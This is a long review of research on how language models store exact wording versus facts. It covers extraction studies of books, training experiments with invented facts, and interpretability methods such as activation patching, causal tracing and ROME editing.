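A continuation that drops a comma and one that gives the wrong year are each one edit from the original, provided that the change of year affects only one token. With a limit of five edits, a 50-token passage with five wrong years would count as a near-verbatim match, while one with six missing commas would not. Cooper and colleagues found continuations that were plainly the right text but exceeded the limit because of punctuation and formatting.

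They print seven near misses in full next to the original text. Six change only punctuation, spacing or spelling, such as "honeycomb" for "honey-comb" in *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The seventh, from an article about the Academy Awards, changes "Executive Committee" to "Award Committee". This is a factual error in a content word, though the same passage gives the year 1956 correctly. None of the seven contains a wrong date or number.

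Seven examples chosen as illustrations can't show how common factual errors are, and five of them come from novels, which contain few dates. To measure the rate, researchers would have to count errors in names, dates and numbers separately from other edits. The published totals combine all edits, so a rise from 1.42% to 2.57% could include many misquoted facts or hardly any.

### When an exact match is not evidence of stored wording

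A model can also complete a passage exactly without having stored it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied the passages that the Pythia models, a family of open models, could reproduce from their training data. They used 32-token prefixes and suffixes, and divided the reproduced passages into three groups:

- **Recite:** the passage has at least six duplicates in the training data. Examples include software licences, religious texts and standard web-page text.
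- **Reconstruct:** the passage follows a simple pattern, either repeating a few tokens or counting upwards.
- **Recollect:** the passage fits neither description, but the model reproduced it anyway.

An exact match in the reconstruct group is weak evidence of memory. Prashanth and colleagues give the example "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which any model that has learned to count can continue, even if it has never seen the sequence. The surrounding text determines the numbers, so they are not in content slots.

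Recited passages made up most of the total at every model size. The recollected share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Reconstruction hardly increased, so the smallest models were already nearly as good as the largest at continuing simple patterns.

The three names come from everyday descriptions of human memory, but the rules classify texts, not processes inside the language model. Prashanth and colleagues were better at predicting which passages a language model had memorized when they used a separate statistical model for each group instead of one for all of them. This is a reason to analyse the groups separately, but it doesn't show that the language model recalls them by three different mechanisms.

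The recollect group is the hardest to interpret because it contains whatever is left over. Much of its ordinary prose is legal or religious text, which one would expect to be widely copied. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the slight differences between translations of a religious text, or in the numbering of similar legal passages. If so, the models had kept the details that distinguish one near-copy from another, even though interference would blur those details.

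Near-copies also make it difficult to say which document a model has memorized. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can complete word for word passages that were never in their training data in that exact form. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It completed 74.4% of the test sequences exactly, though none appeared verbatim in its training data.

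This figure applies to the experiment's own test sequences, not to unseen text in general. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, object that work of this kind treats text as unseen even when the training data contained near-duplicates of it. A model that completes a passage by drawing on near-duplicates has still stored wording, but may have learned it from other documents. The source matters a great deal for proving that a developer used a particular book, but less for determining whether models store wording at all.

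The choice of prompt can also mislead. One earlier method is to search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and take success as evidence that the model memorized the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They then got the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but success with this method isn't enough to show it.

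### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues propose running every test on both text from the training data and similar text that the model cannot have seen. If the model does equally well on both, its success is not evidence of memory.

One test of OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before its training data ended in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model received a 50-token prefix from each passage and had to complete the suffix. With 10-token suffixes, it completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data. The false-positive rate on the unseen passages was 1.84%, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. Those false positives all came from a single 2024 page containing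 text that had been available earlier.

The same comparison can set a threshold for probabilities. The researchers score each of *N* unseen passages by the probability of its exact suffix, then compare the passage they are interested in:

*p*-value = (1 + number of unseen passages scoring at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If four of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the one under test, the *p*-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A researcher who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% would conclude that the model had memorized the passage.

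The probability threshold for counting a suffix as memorized depends heavily on the suffix's length. In the Wikipedia experiment, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 95%, because models often guess short continuations correctly. A 50-token suffix needed only about 0.0009%, far below the usual threshold of 0.1%. The researchers then fixed the false-positive rate at about 0.1% and subtracted it from the results. They found evidence of memorization for 2.64% of the passages with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% of those with 10-token suffixes, even though the model completed far fewer of the longer suffixes exactly.

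The method's reliability depends on how closely the two sets match. For example, nobody can test a model on an unseen Sherlock Holmes story by Arthur Conan Doyle, because there will be no new ones, and a modern mystery would be a looser comparison. A model that fails the test may also still remember the passage.

### Whole books

Average recall rates are low, but recall varies widely between texts. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and tested a 100-token passage at every step. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one suffix the model could recall.

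Llama 3.1 70B could recall only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the first Harry Potter novel, suffixes that the model had at least a 1% chance of generating covered 90.89% of the text, and those with at least a 50% chance covered 43.26%. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, the model generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, coverage at the 1% threshold was 0.38%. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage even at the usual threshold of 0.1%.

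As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The model could recall text in only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of it famous quotations. These included passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. A model can therefore recite a quotation that appears in a book without having been trained on the book.

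In their 2026 work on calibration, Cooper and colleagues found traces of far more text than a model can recite. They compared each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author. For *The Hunger Games*, they used its 2025 prequel, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, but removed quotations from Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen. They set the threshold for each older book at the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage in the newer one. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

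By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would almost never appear in the output. A 95% chance of seeing it once would require a thousand attempts per second for nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, the model could be expected to reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if near matches count.

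More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* falls between these two standards. The model predicts its wording better than it predicts the author's unseen prose, but not well enough to recite it. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens averages about .38 per token, so the model may give a high probability to many of the right words but have little chance of producing them all in a row. A model that can answer questions about a book but cannot recite it therefore hasn't necessarily kept the meaning and lost the wording.

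Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, studied four commercial models from 2025. They supplied a short piece of a book's opening and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Since a model may drop or repeat parts of a book, they looked for long blocks of matching text in the right order. They joined blocks across small gaps and ignored any with fewer than 100 matching words. For the first Harry Potter novel, these were the results:

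| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% doesn't measure how much of the later chapters it had memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. In most of the experiments on copyrighted books, though, the model reproduced 10% or less of the book.

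A long block can contain errors. The scoring method can join two stretches of matching text across a gap of up to ten words, so a wrong name in the middle of a page may not end the block. In one passage from *The Catcher in the Rye*, Grok 3 wrote that old people get a big "kick" out of buying a blanket, where Salinger wrote "bang". A changed date would have had the same small effect on the score.

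Ahmed and colleagues also looked at the output that did not match. For every model and book, this output often kept the original's plot elements, themes and character names. GPT-4.1 produced no block of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count, but it wrote a version of the opening scene in which a pale figure comes out of the trees to face a young nobleman. In the novel the figure's flesh is "pale as milk", while in GPT-4.1's version its armour is "pale as bone".

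This is the closest these studies come to showing that a model retained the gist of a text without its wording. The evidence is weak because Ahmed and colleagues read the output informally, printed two excerpts and warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. GPT-4.1 could also have learned the story from summaries, reviews or fan sites, in which case the scene would not be evidence that it retained the gist from the novel itself.

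## What makes training leave wording, facts or both

The prediction that repetition teaches a model wording and variety teaches it facts is hard to test with ordinary training text. It is difficult to count how often a fact appears in trillions of tokens, and a widely copied passage usually states facts that many other pages state too. Researchers therefore invent facts, write texts about them and add the texts to a model's training data.

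### Invented events in five styles

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to invent 100 events. One was the first trial of a "Ring of Silence Protocol", held at Lake Ypsilon. GPT-4o expanded each event into a compact fact sheet of people, places, dates and reasons, then turned the sheet into 15 documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts.

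The researchers then further trained base models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mixture of 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text. They had also tried 50% and 100% invented text, but at those rates the models seemed to learn only the wording, without ever getting better at predicting related documents.

In the test of memory for wording, each model had to complete the last 50 tokens of a document exactly. Models almost never managed this before training, and never got much better at it for documents outside the training set. The test of memory for facts used 3,036 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the source document. The option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer.

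Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models learned to answer the most questions when they trained on documents in several styles about every event. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference. Models that trained only on fact sheets improved least, although they soon predicted the sheets almost perfectly. The researchers inferred from this that the models had memorized most of the sheets, but they did not report an exact-completion test on them.

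This looks like wording without usable facts, but the fact sheets differed from the documents in more than variety. Each training step used 128 samples, about six of which were invented and came from either the 66 fact sheets or the roughly 1,000 documents. Over 500 steps, a model therefore saw each sheet roughly 40 times and each document about three times. The sheets also covered only two-thirds of the events, though models trained on documents about the same two-thirds still learned more. GPT-4o saw the documents when it wrote the questions, so some answers may not appear in the sheets.

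A more serious problem is that scores also rose on questions about events the models had never been trained on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two-thirds of the events. Its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on those events (13.4 points) and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the rest (12.9 points). Knowledge of particular events therefore explains only about half a point of the gain.

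Flaws in the questions may partly explain the result. An automatic procedure took each question's incorrect options from the answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions. Before training, the model often ranked it first, so learning that such answers are rarely right would raise the score on any event. Other questions had two defensible answers. One asked what a diary had become a symbol of and offered both "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity". Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned general patterns in the invented text rather than separate facts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can memorize a compact text without being able to use it than it is evidence that varied documents teach facts.

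### Wording too weak to recite

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, had more control because they trained their models from scratch. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each model had a counterpart trained on the same ordinary web text with extra passages inserted. They randomly chose whether to insert each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so that they could separate the effect of repetition from that of simplicity, even though popular texts also tend to be simple.

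Some of the insertions came from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as "The company cut 300 jobs on Monday" and "On Monday the company eliminated 300 positions" (an invented example). The researchers inserted one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and later checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability. Both sentences state the same facts, so a model with no memory of the wording would pick the inserted one half the time. The models began to beat that rate after as few as four repetitions.

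Exact recitation took more repetitions than raising a passage's probability. In the recitation test, a model was given the first 50 tokens of an inserted Wikipedia passage and had to produce the next 100 exactly. After four repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the passages measurably higher probabilities, but its rate of exact recitation had not changed. The rate began to rise only at 16 repetitions.

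Both results can hold at once. Suppose two 20-token sentences start out equally likely, and four exposures to one of them raise its average probability per token from .40 to .44. That sentence is now nearly seven times (1.1²⁰) as likely as the other, so it will score higher in the comparison. But the chance that the model produces it in full is .44²⁰, less than one in ten million.

A model may retain something about the wording of a passage it cannot recite, as Llama 3.1 70B did with much of *The Da Vinci Code*. This doesn't support the idea that models, like Sachs's listeners, soon lose the wording and keep the meaning. The comparison is loose, though, because her listeners heard each sentence only once.

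Memory for wording can also cause errors. Wei and colleagues trained models on data that included items from WinoGrande, which tests whether a reader can work out which of two things a sentence refers to. The items come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers. In an invented pair, "The jug did not fit in the box because the ___ was too wide" needs "jug", and the same sentence ending in "too narrow" needs "box". Models trained on one item of a pair did worse on the other than on items from pairs they had never seen. They apparently gave the answer they had learned, even though the changed word made it wrong.

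### One wording or many

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier trained small models on biographies of invented people. A model could recite a biography that appeared in only one wording, but it could not use the facts to answer questions unless the training text expressed them in several ways.

The training objective may explain this. One of the invented biographies in *Hubble* starts with Dora Sloan's country, then gives her birthplace in Arizona, then her university. If the text never varies, the model can predict the university from the whole string of words before it, and nothing in training requires it to connect the university with her name alone. If the wording and order change between versions, her name is one of the few cues that always help predict the university.

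Wei and colleagues tested this by training more models on paraphrased biographies, replacing each repetition of the original with a new paraphrase. Given the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose the right missing detail every time, and the one trained on paraphrases chose it 89% of the time. But given only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better on heavily repeated biographies.

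Paraphrases did not reliably give an advantage, however. The 1-billion-parameter paraphrase model failed when it had to produce the details instead of choosing them from a list. The researchers also paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and inserted them with their answers. Both sizes of model still scored no better than chance on the original questions.

A model that fails to answer a question may have learned the fact poorly, or it may have learned the fact but have no way to get from the question to the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these two possibilities by training models in two stages. They worked mainly with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and made-up countries.

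First, one copy of the model learned 1,000 capitals from plain statements such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same capitals from plain statements and four other forms, including a question, a command and a line of dialogue. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as plain statements. The table shows the share of new capitals that each copy could produce from different prompts.

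| Prompt | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The two copies had learned the new capitals equally well, as the top row shows. But the copy with statement-only training produced none of them after "- Capital of X:", even with four times as much training on the new capitals.

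The missing ability had little to do with any particular fact. Earlier training on currencies instead of capitals raised the score for "- Capital of X:" to 90.0%, and earlier training that paired every country with the wrong capital still raised it to 63.9%. Jang and colleagues also recorded the network's internal activity just before it answered a plain-statement prompt about one country, then copied that activity into the network while it was responding to "- Capital of X:" about another. Accuracy rose from zero to 95.1%. The copied activity came from a different country and could not have supplied the right capital, which must already have been in the weights.

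This changes how to read the result on biographies, because a model that recites a fact in one wording but fails to answer a question about it may still have stored the fact. Varied training text may help mainly by giving the model more ways to retrieve what it has stored. The kind of variety also matters. A small amount of exposure to other request forms (5%) raised the score for "- Capital of X:" to 38.1%, while the same amount of exposure to reworded statements raised it only to 0.3%.

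The effect may be smaller in models with broader training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more recent model, answered 60.3% of the "- Capital of X:" prompts without practice on other forms. Even the practised Pythia model did poorly on "X's capital is", so it had learned a set of fairly specific habits rather than a general ability to look up capitals.

### Recognition before recall

Fuzzy-trace theory says that people form verbatim and gist traces at the same time. Researchers can test a language model repeatedly during training to see what it learns first.

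Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models from four families. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models trained on ten paraphrases of each fact and never saw the test questions. After every pass through the data, the researchers asked for the cure and whether a named substance was the cure, sometimes naming the wrong one. All eight models could judge a suggested answer before they could produce the answer. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never closed for the smallest Phi-4 model.

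Yes-or-no questions are easier, since a guess is right half the time and the question supplies the name. A model that learns a fact gradually would pass this easier test first. The *Hubble* models showed the same order with wording. After four repetitions they favored the sentence they had seen, and after 16 they began to recite passages. Recognition came before recall for both facts and wording, so the order is weak evidence of whether the model stores them separately.

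Davidson and colleagues then continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge suggested answers fell more slowly and levelled off well above that. The models also got steadily worse at predicting the sentences from which they had learned the facts. Because the ability to state the facts declined along with the wording, the results don't clearly match the human pattern, in which the wording fades but knowledge of the content survives. Only recognition of the facts survived, and the researchers did not check whether the models could still recognize the original sentences as well.

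They also rewrote the training sentences to give each question a new answer. The models soon produced only the new answer, but still accepted the old one as correct when asked about it. A witness who has seen a stop sign and later read about a yield sign can similarly remember both. Real news often presents changes in the same way, since reporters who name a new office-holder or give a revised figure rarely add that the old one no longer holds.

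Something similar happens in commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognize the most obscure numbers. They could recognize somewhat better-covered numbers but not produce them, and they could do both for the best-covered. A model may therefore be able to reject a wrong number that it would have produced if asked for the answer.

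### When exact wording appears, and why it needs repeating

None of this shows whether a model learns the facts of a text before its exact wording. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied when a model learns the wording. They chose 64 passages that a fully trained Pythia model could recite and 64 that it could not, then tested copies of the model saved throughout training.

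After 10,000 training steps, early in the run, the model's most probable next token was already correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would later recite, almost double the rate for the other passages. The model's score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same point. It therefore learned much of the exact wording while it was still learning basic grammar. Full recitation came later because it requires 32 correct tokens in a row. The study did not test facts, so it doesn't show whether the model learned the passages' content before their wording.

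It does help to explain why repetition matters. Every training step moves the weights in some direction, and for every passage there is a direction that would make it most predictable. The effect of a step on a passage depends on the angle *θ* between the two:

change in the passage's loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the step) × cos *θ*

The loss is the average penalty for mispredicting the passage, so a lower loss means better memory of it. A training step strengthens the memory if cos *θ* is positive, weakens it if cos *θ* is negative, and barely changes it if cos *θ* is near zero.

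For recited passages with more than five copies in the training data, steps on other text had a negative cosine for most of training. These steps kept overwriting the passages, and only further copies could restore them. For recited passages with five copies or fewer, the cosine stayed around zero, which Eichin and colleagues suggest is why the model could retain them after so few exposures. The figures are approximate because they come from simulating single steps from saved checkpoints of the model, with 32 passages in each group.

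Forgetting in the *Hubble* models fits this account. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memory of them. A model that saw the same passages only in the last quarter remembered more than one that saw them throughout training. After the insertions stopped, the model's memory of the Wikipedia passages and its preference for the sentences it had seen both decayed. Training on more text also weakened memory of passages inserted the same number of times.

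*From Gist to Verbatim* gives the clearest case of gist coming first, in a study of pictures. An image generator was frozen, and only a small added memory, usually eight vectors, was trained to make it reproduce one picture. Partway through training, the generator produced the right person in varying poses, clothes and lighting. Later it produced the same picture every time. By the paper's measures, the error in content halved about 21 times sooner than the error in appearance. A video generator showed a similar order, settling the direction of a moving car before the details of each frame.

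It is unclear whether text would behave the same way. The image generator had been trained on captioned pictures, and the researchers could not rule out that this had led it to put meaning first. For pictures very unlike its training data, the gist stage shrank or disappeared. Changing one token in a sentence can also change the fact it states, whereas a picture can keep the same subject when the pose and lighting vary.

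### Dissociation or variety

A single predictor, without a separate store of gist, can account for the results with both the fact sheets and Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. When its training text doesn't vary, it learns to rely on cues that a question lacks, so the variety of the examples is enough to produce the difference.

The paraphrased biographies in *Hubble* come closer to a dissociation, because each kind of training led to better results on one of the tests. Both kinds used the same number of exposures, which avoids the main problem with the fact sheets. But each model did best with the cue that its training had favoured, as the same explanation predicts. Both tests also measured knowledge of facts, so neither isolated memory for wording.

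Jang and colleagues' two models did equally well on the new capitals with one form of request and got almost opposite results with another. This is a dissociation between having a fact and being able to retrieve it, rather than between wording and facts. Both models had learned the capitals from the same wording. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on unrelated facts also showed a split between recall and recognition, but wording and facts were not separated in any test so far.

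Two abilities can change in opposite directions without belonging to separate stores. *From Gist to Verbatim* tested 30 of its small memories, each trained on a different person's face, with new pictures of the same 30 people. Midway through training, the memory that best fit a new picture belonged to the right person about 80% of the time, but that figure fell towards chance as the memories came to reproduce their own pictures exactly. Memory for the exact picture improved while memory for the person got worse, although both depended on the same few vectors.

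## Where wording and facts are held inside the network

A researcher who has a model's weights can change one part of the network in the middle of a sentence and see how this affects the next word, which psychologists cannot do with people. If the network stores wording and facts separately, researchers should be able to use such changes to locate them in different places.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token begins as a vector, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens into the current one, and from feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform each token's vector separately.

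state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model has to produce "Seattle" at the word "of", and only attention can carry information about the Needle to that position.

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal state affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the vector at a chosen token and layer. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the vector at the matching place with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as normal. If the output changes, the state at that place affects it. Jang and colleagues used this technique in their experiment on capitals.

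Copying a state from a normal run into a damaged one shows whether that state carries enough information to restore the answer. To find out whether the answer depends on the original state, researchers replace it with an irrelevant one during a normal run. Neither test shows which weights hold the information, because the vector at any layer contains what all the earlier layers have added.

### Single facts

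Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, which makes them an obvious place to look for memories. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work like a lookup table. A layer compares its input *x* with thousands of vectors called keys. Each key has a partner, called its value, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match the input:

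output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …, where *mᵢ* = *f*(*x* · *kᵢ*)

In their model the function *f* turns negative matches into zero, so a value contributes only if its key fits.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines 160 keys from the feed-forward layers of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, the researchers found the 25 training texts that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns mostly concerned wording. For example, one key responded to texts ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns concerned subject matter, such as television shows.

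The keys respond to kinds of text, not to particular passages, and they work together, so the apparent physical separation of wording from meaning is not a clean one. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in it. Researchers still use the key-value description, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but a fact need not correspond to a single key-value pair.

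Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the entries, or neurons, behind particular facts in BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised each neuron's activity in steps from zero to its normal level and added up its effect on the probability of "Dublin". They kept only neurons that scored highly for several differently worded prompts about the same fact, which left about four per fact. On average, setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%.

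A 29% reduction leaves most of the probability in place, so these four neurons are not the only place the fact is stored. The filtering step also limits what the study can show about wording, because it removed the neurons most specific to one wording before the main analysis. Dai and colleagues discarded neurons that responded to only some of the prompts because they thought these probably carried information about grammar or vocabulary.

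Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It takes three runs of the model on a prompt about, say, the Space Needle:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every internal state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
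- In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer.

effect of a state = *p*(Seattle | noise, state restored) − *p*(Seattle | noise)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from .923 to .001. A state that raised it to .5 would have an effect of about .5.

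Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer state to its original value at the last token of the name could recover 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to where the model produces its answer.

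To test this, they wrote new facts into a single MLP with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP's second weight matrix, *W*, as a store that returns a value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they found its key *k* by averaging the layer's activity on the name after 50 random openings. They then searched for a value that would make the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix so that the key returned it:

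new *W* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

*Λ* is proportional to the difference between the desired value and the value the matrix returned before the edit. *C* summarizes how keys vary in ordinary text, and the factor *C*⁻¹*k* keeps the change small for inputs whose keys are unlike the Space Needle's. In one set of 10,000 tests, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary retraining of a single layer did so 99.6% of the time, but its new answers carried over to a paraphrase less than half the time.

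### When tracing and editing disagree

Tracing results barely helped predict whether edits would succeed when Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If facts are stored where tracing locates them, edits should work best there. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default because, on average, tracing locates facts in the early and middle layers. Edits to layer 6 also worked for many facts that tracing located elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They worked slightly less well for facts with stronger traces at layer 6 (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

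ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in its scores for tracing to predict. But results were similar with other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, whereas editing shows where a change can override the answer. Every layer adds to the same running total, so one strong addition can outweigh what several other layers contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the researchers made the edit. Similarly, switching off a component may stop the model from reciting a passage even if that component did not store the words.

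Later work complicates this result. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores and editing success were strongly correlated across layers in LLaDA (rank correlation .98) but much less so in Dream (.33). *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that edits guided by causal tracing change the components that extract a fact more than those that look it up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats localization as a useful starting point but not a full explanation, though editing methods newer than ROME still rely on causal tracing.

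The layer where a fact appears to be stored also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used three prompts to trace a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. The trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The weights were the same each time, so either the model retrieved the fact through different layers or the tracing method is imprecise.

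*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether ROME edits facts. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the edits worked much less well on prompts that used a synonym or reversed the relation than on the prompts used to make the edits. The paper concludes that ROME changes associations between particular tokens, which would mean that researchers studying facts have partly been measuring wording.

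### Whole passages

A recited passage is harder to trace than a fact because it is dozens of tokens long. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers. They compared 442 passages that the model could recite with 12,422 on which it went wrong within about ten tokens. For each passage, they calculated gradients, which show how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions. The recited passages involved many layers, but more of their gradient was in the lower ones.

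One early attention head attended mainly to the rarest tokens in the prefix, such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" in a newsletter notice. The correlation between its attention to a token and the token's frequency was −0.97. Correct recitation could also depend on a single rare token. In one passage, replacing "email" with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, although "email" came about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

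Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use it to look the passage up, much as someone searching for Roosevelt's speech would type "infamy" rather than "which". They also found that retraining only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients disrupted recitation more than retraining all of them, and did less harm to other text. But activation patching pointed to different components.

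Eichin and colleagues found another influential head in the first layer of a small model. When they switched it off, the model could recite only six of the memorized passages they tested. They consider the rest of the model largely intact because its average loss per token on other text rose by only about 0.25. If that figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical correct token became about 22% less likely. Recitation required 32 correct tokens in a row, so general damage on this scale could have broken some recitations even if the head had no special role in memory.

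### How much of a recitation is memory

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model needs any dedicated weights to recite a memorized passage. They propose that the model instead rebuilds the passage largely with its ordinary ability to predict text.

They continued training partly trained Pythia models in two versions, one on only the original training data and the other on the same data with some new passages inserted. They drew 100 passages from news, encyclopedia articles, code, academic papers and novels that appeared after the original data ended. They also made a shuffled version of each passage, with the same tokens in random order. To measure memory, they prompted the model with many stretches of a passage and recorded the longest exact continuation.

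After one exposure, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce, at its peak, about 12 tokens of a normal passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. The conditions favoured memory because the learning rate was about double the normal one for that stage and the training step included 128 passages instead of the usual 1,024.

Models sometimes recite text that seems to appear only once or twice in their training data. Huang and colleagues examined such cases and found that 54% followed a template, 21% were variants of other texts, 17% continued a numbered or repeating pattern, and 8% combined common phrases. In their examples, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the passage could already produce the text or a close variant.

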